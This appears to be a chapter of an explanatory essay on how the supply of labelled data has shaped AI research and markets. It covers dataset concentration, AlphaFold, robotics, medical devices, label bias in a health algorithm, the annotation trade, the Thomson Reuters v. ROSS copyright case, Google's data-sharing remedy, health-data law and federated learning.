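In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, led a review that nearly ended American government funding for machine translation. He thought the field rewarded impressive theories over working systems. Speech recognition later lost much of its funding too. When DARPA, the US defence research agency, resumed funding speech recognition around 1986, it asked several teams to work on the same problem, and it later did the same for translation. The linguist Mark Liberman calls this the common task method. Every team gets the same labelled training examples, and a referee scores their systems on a test set that the teams never see.

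This gave DARPA a way to compare teams without having to judge their theories. It also made the field easy to enter, because a newcomer could download the data and get a score that others would accept. Liberman observed that error rates under this method tend to fall by a fixed percentage each year until they reach a floor. At 10% a year, the error halves in about seven years. Translation, speech and image recognition all had shared tests of this kind, including Switchboard for speech and the ImageNet competition for images.

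Researchers have come to rely on a small number of these datasets. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues studied 133 research areas, such as face recognition, using a public catalogue of machine-learning papers from 2015 to 2020. For each area they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when papers use all the datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one. By 2020 the median was 0.60, the score of an area where seven papers use one dataset and three other datasets have one paper each. After adjusting for the size and age of each area, the coefficient rose by about 0.11 over the period, though by less in language research. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

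*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found a similar concentration: the top 5% of image datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. *DataFinder* (2023) found that in every field, more than half of the papers using public data used at least one of the field's five most popular datasets. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a set of recordings from a car driving around a German city.

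Concentration alone doesn't show that data steers research, because popular problems also attract datasets. Koch and colleagues also consider some concentration healthy, since it makes results comparable. Their figures on borrowed datasets are better evidence that data steers research. In the typical area, most of the available datasets were made for that area's own problem, yet most papers used datasets made for a different one. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation used data designed for image generation. Researchers apparently chose a well-known test over one that fitted their question.

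A public archive at the University of California, Irvine, supplied many researchers with ready-made datasets. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) argues that this led them to concentrate on classification and on predicting numbers, at the expense of other problems.

### Do advances wait for data?

In a 2016 essay for Edge, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested that a shortage of good datasets, more than of algorithms, had held back AI's best-known advances. For each advance, he compared how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time.

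| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Beating the world chess champion | 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Translating Arabic and Chinese | 2005 | 17 years | under a year |
| Winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| Playing 29 Atari games | 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

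Wissner-Gross found that at the time of well-known AI breakthroughs, the algorithms behind them were about 18 years old on average and the datasets less than three. He inferred that useful algorithms are often published years before somebody supplies the data they need.

The comparison depends heavily on which dates he chose. He dated each algorithm from the first version of the idea but often dated the dataset from its latest version. The text collection behind the *Jeopardy!* system, for example, counts as one year old because its makers had updated it a year earlier. The program that named objects in 2014 used a new network design based on a 25-year-old idea. If he had dated the design instead, the dataset would have been older than the algorithm. He also looked only at successes, so the list leaves out any dataset that produced no advance. The Atari "dataset" was a set of games that the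 program learned to play from rewards, without labels.

AlexNet sharply improved results on ImageNet with hardly any new training pictures, which is clear evidence against the claim that only data was missing. The six cases do support the weaker claim that an advance needs a suitable dataset and that researchers had underrated the work of making one.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. Biologists can read the sequence fairly cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1971 they have deposited the shapes they found in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. They worked out these shapes to study particular proteins, so the archive is a by-product, like the European Union's translations.

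By 2021, researchers had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). If each structure had taken six months, these labels would represent 50,000 years of work, more than any company could have paid for to train one system.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the position of every non-hydrogen atom in a protein from the protein's sequence and related sequences from other organisms. The training label is the protein's measured structure. The loss function lines up the predicted and measured structures at one small piece of the protein, measures how far the predicted atoms are from their measured positions, and repeats this for the other pieces. The network therefore has to place each part of the protein correctly relative to the others.

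The team also used pseudo-labels. They had a trained network predict the unsolved structures of about 350,000 proteins, kept its most confident predictions, and trained a new network on these and the real structures together. This made the system considerably more accurate, but the first network was already highly accurate after training on the archive alone.

Protein research also had a common task. Every two years the CASP competition asks teams to predict structures that biologists have solved but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's typical error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best system's was 2.8. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.)

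The other teams could use the same archive, so the data can't explain why AlphaFold 2 beat them. Jumper and colleagues credit a new network design that builds in knowledge of geometry and evolution. Wissner-Gross's measure also depends heavily on the choice of dates in this case. In 2020 the archive was 49 years old, and the kind of network that inspired parts of AlphaFold 2 was three years old. Counting from the archive's latest additions would make the data newer than the network.

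Silver and Hassabis hoped that methods like AlphaGo Zero's would work on protein folding, but DeepMind's successful system learned mainly from protein structures that people had measured.

### Robots

No comparable archive exists for robots. A robot that folds towels has to turn what its cameras show into movements of its arms and fingers, so the natural label is the right movement at each moment. People fold towels every day, but nobody records the positions and forces of their fingers. Videos on the web show the hands without those measurements.

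Robotics companies therefore make their own labels. In one method, a person steers the robot by remote control while software records the camera images and the commands. In another, people wear cameras or hold instrumented grippers while they do ordinary jobs. An hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's time, whereas developers of speech systems can download thousands of hours of already captioned speech from a website.

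In November 2025 the American company Generalist AI announced a model that had learned from 270,000 hours of recorded handling of objects. It said it was adding 10,000 hours a week, which is equivalent to 250 people each recording for 40 hours. The 270,000 hours were about 40% of the amount of audio that OpenAI had collected for Whisper three years earlier. The company reported that more data reduced the error on new tasks roughly according to a power law, as it does in speech and translation. Much of that evidence concerns how well the model predicted recorded movements, which is easier to measure than whether a robot finishes a job in an unfamiliar kitchen.

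The variety of places where robots record data seems to matter, as well as the number of hours. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence, another American company, showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. The mobile robots supplied only about 400 hours of recordings, from around 100 places, which the company combined with data from other robots and the web. The robots still made mistakes, and small errors matter little in tidying.

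Progress on walking has needed far fewer recordings, because a simulator can calculate whether a robot has fallen over and give a reward. Simulating a towel or a slippery plate accurately is much harder. So even within robotics, the skills that are easy to score automatically have tended to improve first.

### Which medical systems reach the market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of medical devices that use AI. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 FDA authorisations from 1995 to 2025, of which 1,094 were in radiology. Radiology's share peaked at 85.5% in 2020–2022 and fell to 77.5% in 2023–2025. A July 2026 study, covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, found few AI devices in many specialties that provide much of American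 medical care.

Radiology had an unusually good supply of labels. Hospitals began storing scans in a standard digital format decades before they did so for most other records, and a radiologist normally writes a report on each scan. Hospitals therefore accumulate scans paired with expert readings, although the law limits who can use them.

Lee and Youn did not measure the supply of data, and their figures suggest other influences on the concentration of devices in radiology. Large established manufacturers, many of which sell scanners, obtained 93.0% of their authorisations in radiology. Start-ups had no scanners to sell, but 71.8% of their authorisations were also in radiology, which suggests that selling scanners is only part of the reason. The approval process may also favour fields that already have devices, because 96% of authorisations went through a route that requires a device to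 be substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

Recent growth in other specialties fits the data explanation, though the numbers are small. Authorisations in gastroenterology and urology rose from 4 in 2020–2022 to 19 in 2023–2025, after researchers had assembled annotated videos of colonoscopies. Pathology authorisations rose from 1 to 6 as laboratories digitised their slides.

A label in radiology is usually an expert's opinion of an image, which developers can collect immediately. To measure whether a device makes patients healthier, they would have to follow patients for months or years. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 3 of 1,357 devices had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The others may well help patients, but agreement with a radiologist doesn't show that they do.

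### A label that stands in for the real aim

American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complicated needs. Places are limited, so many systems use software to find the patients who need the extra care most. Insurers record every payment but nobody records need, so one widely used algorithm learned to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

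Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the effect of this choice in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They compared the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital with the patients' medical records. The hospital automatically considered anyone in the top 3% of scores for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score.

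The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so testing it against its label, cost, would not have revealed a problem. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm correctly predicted this lower spending, and the hospital treated it as lower need. More data of the same kind would not have corrected that mistake.

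To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained new models on the same inputs, using total costs, avoidable costs such as emergency visits, or the number of active chronic illnesses as the label. The share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the label was total costs and 26.7% when it was chronic illnesses. The algorithm's manufacturer found the same disparity in its own records of 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with costs, which reduced the excess of chronic illnesses among Black patients at the cut-off by 84%. The manufacturer still had to find a measure of health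 in the records, and a count of diagnoses is also a proxy for health, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses.

Adding more inputs is a poor substitute for a better label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that an extra input can make a system better at predicting the label but worse at predicting the outcome it is meant to predict. This happens when, with the other inputs held fixed, the new input is correlated with the label in one direction and with the outcome in the other. For example, arrests often serve as a label for crime, but police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. Including the neighbourhood may improve the prediction of arrests and worsen the prediction of crimes.

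Detecting some distorted labels takes little data once there is a second measure to compare them with. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a test to health costs and chronic illnesses and could identify the less biased label using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

### Occupations and languages without tests

The newest language models learn from tasks that can be marked by a program or against a scoring guide, so a shortage of tests now restricts developers much as a shortage of labelled examples used to. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* (2026) estimates how much work the available tests cover. It starts from a US government list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. Mercor chose 29 public sets of tests that require a model to carry out work, and used a language model to match each test question to the tasks it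 resembled. A task counted as covered if it matched at least five questions.

Only 208 occupations had at least one covered task, and only 924 tasks (about 5%) were covered. The map includes 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations and 9 of 62 education occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

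Mercor sells such tests to AI developers, so it gains if they believe large gaps remain. Some of its own tests are among the 29. Its method probably understates coverage, because it limited the number of tests from each field, left out those that leading models already pass, and could not include tests that developers keep private. Mercor calls the figures provisional. On the other hand, one covered task is a low bar for an occupation, since lawyers, for example, have 22 tasks on the government's list.

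Tests cover many of the tasks lawyers do but barely any of those done by legal secretaries and court clerks. All three occupations are about equally exposed to AI, so exposure alone doesn't explain the gaps. A task is more likely to have a test if the total wages paid in its occupation are large. Developers now pay people to create ways of scoring the work, so money can produce labels that didn't exist before. The exercise company would buy its plans if its market were rich enough. Occupations with fewer workers or lower pay won't have these labels until somebody pays for them.

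Similarly, most of the world's 7,000 languages have too little text or recorded speech for ordinary training, and few of their speakers are customers a software company would pay to reach.

General language models can draft a letter, plan a lesson or summarise a meeting without anyone having labelled examples of that particular job. This could mean that the supply of labels now matters much less, but some of these jobs had labels that nobody noticed, like the translations in PaLM's training text, and others resemble tasks for which developers did collect demonstrations or preferences. Mercor's map therefore shows that public tests can provide little evidence of how well models do in the other 715 occupations, not that models fail at them.

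The best evidence of how models do on untested work comes from tests built later. For Omnilingual MT, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) used Bible translations to check general models in about 1,560 languages, and found that the models could often understand a rare language but failed to write it. A user who doesn't read the language could not notice the failure. Rare languages are an extreme case because they have so little text, far less than office work does. But Faisal's account of the leading models suggests a similar weakness in work without a checkable answer.

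A model may do better than anyone expects at a job it hasn't been tested on, but the developer has no score to improve and no reward to train on. If a court clerk rejects a form that a model filled in for a legal secretary, that rejection is the label the developer needs, but the developer usually never learns of it.

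## Who can obtain labelled data, and on what terms

A developer without labels for a task can make them, buy them, collect them from users, copy them from the web or, in a few cases, obtain them under a law or court order. Each route suits different organisations.

| Route | Who can use it | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make them | Anyone who can pay the staff | Wages | Slow for a small firm |
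| Buy them | Mostly large AI developers | Up to hundreds of dollars an hour for experts | The supplier learns what the buyer is working on |
| Collect them from users | Firms with popular products | Very little per label | Privacy law |
| Copy them from the web | Anyone with the technical skill | Collecting and cleaning | Copyright and websites' terms |
| Obtain them by law | Approved applicants | Fees and waiting | Permitted purposes only |

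An organisation can make its own labels without a competitor's permission. But start-ups can seldom pay for labelling on the scale of Baidu's speech recordings, which would have taken decades of work to transcribe. This favours organisations whose staff already produce labels in their ordinary work, such as hospitals and legal publishers.

### The trade in expert work

By 2025 each leading AI developer was spending roughly $1 billion a year on annotation, according to *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025), a paper from an American advocacy group. Much of the recent growth is in annotation that only specialists can do.

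Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, took in about $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models that other products rely on. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises these figures in Chinese from a financial document that The Information obtained. About two thirds of the revenue, some $410 million, went to contractors. At $100 an hour, that would pay about 4,000 people to work full time for the six months.

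Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 56% by 2030.

In November 2026 Mercor, which sells labelled data, raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), argued in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that ordinary companies can now train a capable open model further with a fraction of a leading developer's resources. If so, many more firms could make use of bought labels. However, Foody sells those labels, and ordinary companies so far supply little of Mercor's revenue. The company forecasts that start-ups and large businesses will together outspend the model makers by 2028.

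### What the work pays

In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers to help train AI systems, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The table compares those rates with reported pay for annotators in Kenya and India.

| Work | Reported pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Civil rights lawyers, advertised in 2026 | up to $400 |
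| Specialists in condensed matter physics, advertised in 2026 | $170 |
| Software engineers, advertised in 2026 | up to $120 |
| People recording speech in Indian languages for Karya, 2023 | about $5 |
| Kenyan staff labelling text for OpenAI, 2021–22 | $1.32 to $2 after tax |

The comparison is rough because the advertised rates are mostly maximums and an expert may get only a few hours of work, whereas the Kenyan figures are take-home pay for full-time jobs some years earlier. Even so, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of at least 200.

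The Kenyan figures come from a *Time* magazine investigation in January 2023. OpenAI wanted a program that could detect abusive text, so it paid Sama, an outsourcing company, to have workers in Nairobi read and classify descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. Under the contract, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, several times what the workers took home. Workers told *Time* that they read between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and some described lasting distress. Sama disputed the figures and said the quota was 70 passages and pay was up to $3.74 an hour after tax.

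Karya, a non-profit organisation in India, pays workers nearly 20 times the local minimum wage and pays them again when it resells their recordings. *Time* presented it as an exception in India's annotation trade, so its rate is weak evidence of what other annotators there earn.

In China, small firms in provincial towns did much of the early labelling work. Vice visited some of them around 2018 and found workers in their late teens and early twenties. One 18-year-old spent 20 minutes tracing the white lines in a single photograph of a car park. A man who ran a website for finding such work said more than 6,000 labelling outfits had registered on it.

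Much of the difference in pay comes from how many people can do the work. Few people can judge whether a legal argument would hold up in court, while almost anyone can learn to trace a parking space. Software also now does much of this kind of outlining, as it did for SAM 3.

### What a supplier knows

A company that buys labels has to tell the supplier what it wants the labels for. Hovde points out that annotation companies often work alongside a developer's engineers during training, so they can learn which abilities the developer wants a future model to have. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, some of Scale's other customers looked for a new supplier.

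Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack in March 2026, in which the attackers got in through another company's software or services. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by 22 July, according to the Chinese summary. Dina says Mercor lost the Meta account because of the breach. Mercor's other large customers evidently stayed, since its June revenue was running at $2 billion a year.

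Hovde notes that the Chinese government may require Chinese AI companies to use data processed in mainland China, which would limit what they can order from suppliers abroad.

### How Westlaw's summaries became training data

The first American appeals court ruling on copying for AI training concerned labelled data. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, publishes court opinions with headnotes, which its editors write for lawyers. Each headnote briefly summarises one point of law in an opinion and links to the relevant passage. The opinions are free of copyright, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes.

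ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that answered a lawyer's plain-language question with passages from court opinions. It had about ten million opinions but lacked examples showing which passages answered which questions. ROSS asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor.

ROSS then bought about 25,000 memos from the company LegalEase. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, describes how the drafters made them. They first turned a headnote into a question. For instance, a headnote stating that a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days might become "Must a landlord return a deposit within 30 days?" They then chose four to six passages from opinions and labelled each one great, good, topical or irrelevant, using each label at least once. The "great"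 passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

Westlaw's editors had therefore indirectly supplied both the question and the best answer. ROSS used about 80% of the memos for training and 20% for validation. Users of the finished product saw only passages from the opinions, never a headnote.

### What the courts decided

Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in 2020. Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge, left most of the dispute to a jury in 2023, then changed his mind shortly before the trial. In his new decision, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Bibas (2025) compared 2,830 headnotes one by one with the memo questions and the court opinions. For 2,243 of the headnotes, he thought the question was so similar to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable jury could doubt the copying.

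ROSS argued that the headnotes were too close to the opinions to deserve copyright. Bibas compared an editor to a sculptor, who makes something original by choosing what to cut away from a block of marble. He then considered ROSS's main defence, fair use, which allows some copying without permission. American courts weigh at least four factors:

| Factor | What Bibas found | Favours |
|---|---|---|
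| Purpose of the copying | Commercial, to build a tool with much the same purpose as Westlaw | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Headnotes involve only modest creativity | ROSS |
| Amount used | Users of ROSS never saw the headnotes | ROSS |
| Effect on the market | ROSS meant to replace Westlaw, and copying could harm a market in training data | Thomson Reuters |

He gave most weight to the first and last factors and ruled for Thomson Reuters. In his view, ROSS could have written its own questions and answers, or paid LegalEase to write them, without copying. That would have been expensive for a young company. At an hour each, 25,000 memos would have taken one lawyer more than 12 years.

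On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision. Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion, called the dispute an ordinary copyright case. She accepted that training a program on the headnotes was slightly different from showing them to readers, but described the use as "minimally transformative at best", as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports. The appeal covered only whether the headnotes were original and whether the copying was fair. A jury may still have to decide which of the 2,243 copyrights were valid, and Bibas left thousands of other headnotes for trial.

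The part of the ruling that matters most to other developers concerns the market in training data. According to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), the court found that a market for licensing headnotes to train AI was developing quickly, and noted that Thomson Reuters trained its own products on them. The absence of licences to other companies did not prove that there was no market. Critics call this kind of reasoning circular, because an owner could always have charged for a use if the law required payment. In June 2025 two trial judges in California, ruling on books used to train language models, refused to count lost training licences as harm to authors, which is hard to reconcile with this court's reasoning.

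Bibas based his finding of infringement on the wording of the memo questions. He didn't decide whether ROSS would have infringed if it had written fresh questions and used Westlaw only to find the passage that answered each one. Those matches between question and passage were the labels the search engine had to learn.

### Why the generative AI cases differ

Most of the pending lawsuits concern generative AI, which produces new text or images. In *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, Jahner (2026) identifies three differences between ROSS's case and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. ROSS's program only retrieved existing passages, the headnotes were less creative than novels or journalism, and ROSS competed directly with the company it copied from. A language model trained on a million novels is a less obvious substitute for any one of them.

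Bibas said his decision covered only non-generative AI, and the appeals court drew the same line. Opinions differ on how long courts will keep to that distinction. Madigan (2026), writing on behalf of copyright owners, takes the view stated in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other courts to test the reasoning almost immediately.

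How a developer obtained its data can matter as much as how it used them. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a California judge found that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files. In October 2026 Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that it had breached their websites' terms and bypassed technical barriers against copying. If those claims succeed, a developer could be liable for how it collected text even if training on that text was lawful.

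Contracts also restrict the use of models' answers as labels. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models. This prohibits much distillation, although a company that finds such answers on public web pages has not necessarily agreed to the terms.

### Clicks as labels

A company with many users can collect labels without asking anyone to annotate data. If a person searches for "jaguar top speed", skips the first two results and clicks the third, the click indicates that the third page looked better for that query than the two above it. This comparison has the same form as the contractors' comparisons that trained InstructGPT's reward model, and engineers can use the same loss function. If the person returns within seconds and clicks another result, the third page probably didn't answer the question.

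Clicks are noisy labels because people tend to click whatever is near the top. Suppose every searcher looks at the first result and 30% click it, while half look at the third and 20% of all searchers click it. The first result gets more clicks, but 40% of the people who looked at the third clicked it. Engineers can estimate how often people look at each position by occasionally swapping results.

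A company must already have users to collect labels from their behaviour. In the US government's search monopoly case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google collected as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing did in more than 17 years. A rival can pay people to rate results, but it cannot buy comparable numbers of clicks on rare queries.

### What Google must share

In August 2024 Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make it their default search engine. In his remedies decision of September 2025, he ordered Google to give "qualified competitors" a single snapshot of certain facts about the pages in its search index, and the user data behind two of its ranking systems, Glue and RankEmbed.

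Glue's data include the query, the results Google showed, and what people did next, such as what they clicked and how long they stayed on the results page. RankEmbed learned from search logs and from scores given by paid human raters, so a competitor would receive both labels that users produced by searching and labels that Google had paid for. Mehta did not order Google to share its advertising data. Competitors have to meet security standards, and Google has to protect users' privacy before sharing any data.

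That last condition could remove much of the value. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters identified one woman from her searches. Rare queries are the most likely to identify someone, and they are also the ones a small search engine most needs help with. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already requires Google to share search data with rivals. Google's first version of the shared data left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users had entered over 13 months. DuckDuckGo, a competitor, complained that this removed about 99% of queries.

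Both sides have appealed Mehta's decisions. In July 2026 the enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states also want a ban on paying for default placement (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026), which would remove the legal basis for the duty to share data.

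The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), but they still disagree about how to carry out the order. Google told the trial court in the autumn that the enforcers' proposals went further than Mehta had intended (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

### Health records

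Hospital scans and reports contain private details about patients. In the European Union, health data has special legal protection, and a hospital generally needs a specific legal ground to use it for anything beyond care. In the United States, a hospital may share records without patients' consent after removing 18 kinds of identifying detail, including exact dates. Without dates, a developer may be unable to tell whether a patient returned to hospital after three days or three months, which could be the outcome the system should predict.

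The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025, will create a common way to get access to health data. From March 2029, hospitals and other holders of such data will have to make many kinds of records available for research and other approved purposes, which expressly include training and testing algorithms. The requirement will extend to genetic data and some other categories in 2031.

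A university or company will apply to a health data access body in a member state, describing the data it needs and why. The body normally has three months to decide and can extend this by three more. If it approves, the applicant works on the records inside a secure computer system and may take out only results that do not identify anyone. The applicant pays fees. The regulation bans uses such as advertising and setting insurance premiums. Patients can opt out.

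For a start-up without hospital partners, this could be much better than negotiating with each hospital separately. But a trained network can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, so regulators will have to decide when a model counts as an anonymous result that may leave the secure system. The records also contain only the labels that doctors and insurers had reason to create, and these can be poor measures of health, as medical costs were in the American algorithm.

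### Sending the model to the data

Federated training tries to avoid moving records at all. A central server sends a copy of the model to each hospital, which trains it on its own patients and sends back only the changed weights. The server averages them, giving more influence to hospitals with more examples, and repeats the process:

*w* = Σ (*n*(k) / *n*) × *w*(k)

Here *w*(k) is a weight after training at hospital k, *n*(k) is that hospital's number of examples, and *n* is the total. If one hospital with 300 scans returns a weight of 2.0 and another with 100 scans returns 3.0, the new weight is 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 3.0 = 2.25.

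Federated learning works on a large scale when the partners are committed. Pati and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, trained a network to outline brain tumours using scans of 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Its outlines of the part of the tumour that surgeons target were 33% better than those of a model trained on a small public collection. The comparison shows the value of more data but not how federated training compares with pooling the same scans. In the MELLODDY project, which ended in 2022, ten competing drug companies used federated learning to train on each other's confidential laboratory results, and all ten improved their own models.

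Such projects are still unusual. *Federated machine learning in healthcare* (Teo et al., 2024) reviewed 612 studies and classed only 5.2% as real-life applications. Most of the others were proofs of concept, in which one research team often divided up a dataset it already held.

Federated training removes the need to copy records, but much of the legal and practical work remains. Researchers have reconstructed training images from the updates that a participant sends back, so partners may need extra protection, such as added noise, which can lower accuracy. Hospitals still have to agree on who owns the model and who is responsible for its mistakes. They also have to label their data in the same way. If one hospital's doctors include the swelling around a tumour in its outline and another's leave it out, the server averages two networks trained for different tasks, and nobody running the server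 can look at the scans to find the mismatch.

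## Whether labelled data gives a lasting advantage

Ng argued that data protects a business better than software because competitors can copy software more easily. Researchers published most of their ideas and much of their code, so he expected that many leading teams could reproduce a rival's software in one or two years at most, but he considered a rival's data "exceedingly difficult" to get. The only other scarce resource he named was talent, meaning people who can adapt free software to a company's own data.

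Labelled data gives a business a lasting advantage only if competitors can't get an equivalent and having more of it makes the product noticeably better.

### The feedback loop

A product with many users collects many labels, as a search engine does from clicks. The labels improve the product, and the better product attracts more users, who supply more labels. If this went on indefinitely, the first company to get ahead would stay ahead.

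How far the loop runs depends on how strongly users respond to quality. Suppose a company's error follows the power law with a *b* of 0.3, so that 10% more labelled examples remove about 3% of the errors. If every 1% cut in errors brings 2% more users, the company gains 6% more users. Labels from those users bring in another 3.6%, then 2.2%, and so on, with each round 0.6 times the size of the last. The company's data levels off at about 25% more than it started with. Growth would continue without levelling off only if every 1% cut in errors brought more than 3.3% new users (1 divided by 0.3), which is probably rare for a product that already works.

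The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright set out the conditions for a lasting advantage in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020). Customer data has to add a lot to the value of the product and keep adding value as more comes in. It should stay relevant for a long time, and competitors should be unable to buy it or copy the improvements it leads to. What the company learns from one customer should also help it serve others.

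By these standards, labelled data gives the maker of a smart thermostat little lasting advantage, because a new manufacturer's thermostat can also learn a household's habits in a few days. The advantage is much stronger for collision-warning systems, because unusual road situations keep turning up and carmakers care about eliminating the last few errors.

Hagiu and Wright also distinguish this loop from the network effects that protect a social network. Unlike someone leaving a social network, a person who changes thermostats doesn't need friends to change too. A newcomer with a good enough product can therefore win customers from the leader one at a time.

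### What a tenfold lead is worth

We can use the power law to estimate roughly how much a lead in data helps. The table shows how many times more errors a rival makes than the leader if their designs are equally good.

| *b* | Rival has a tenth of the data | Rival has a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

When *b* is low, a rival needs a very large amount of data to catch up but loses little by being behind. Hestness and colleagues measured a *b* close to 0.3 for speech recognition.

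Doubling the error rate matters more to some customers than to others. Suppose a journalist transcribes a 1,500-word interview, and one speech recogniser gets 2% of the words wrong while another gets 4% wrong. The second leaves 60 words to correct instead of 30, perhaps two minutes of extra work, which the journalist might accept for a lower price. A carmaker choosing between a system that misses 2 pedestrians in every million encounters and one that misses 4 would pay a great deal for the better one.

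The gap in error rates also shrinks in absolute terms as both companies collect more data. If the leader's error is 5% and the rival's is 10%, ten times as much data for each brings them to about 2.5% and 5%. The rival still makes twice as many errors, but the difference has fallen from 5 percentage points to 2.5. The difference almost disappears as both approach the error rate that more data cannot reduce.

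### Shrinking returns

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* (2018) that data has decreasing returns like any other input to production. His example was a program that names dog breeds, which gains less accuracy from each additional photograph it trains on. He also noted that the steady progress in the ImageNet competition came from better algorithms, better hardware and more experience, not from more pictures. A company can acquire all three without owning more data than its rivals.

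Varian had an obvious interest in the question, since regulators were asking whether Google's data kept competitors out. The ImageNet figures support his point that data was not the only source of improvement. But they are little help in judging a company whose rivals have far less data, because every ImageNet competitor had the same pictures.

*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) studies Amazon's weekly forecasts of how much of each product it would sell. The label for each forecast is the actual sales figure, which arrives a week or more later at no extra cost. Amazon can gain data by selling a product for longer or by selling more products of the same kind. In theory, both should help at a shrinking rate, and the part of the error due to a short history should halve each time the history quadruples in length.

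Amazon's forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew, but by less and less. Adding similar products made almost no difference in most lines of merchandise. Forecasts also improved over the years even after the researchers controlled for both kinds of data, probably because Amazon's software and computers got better.

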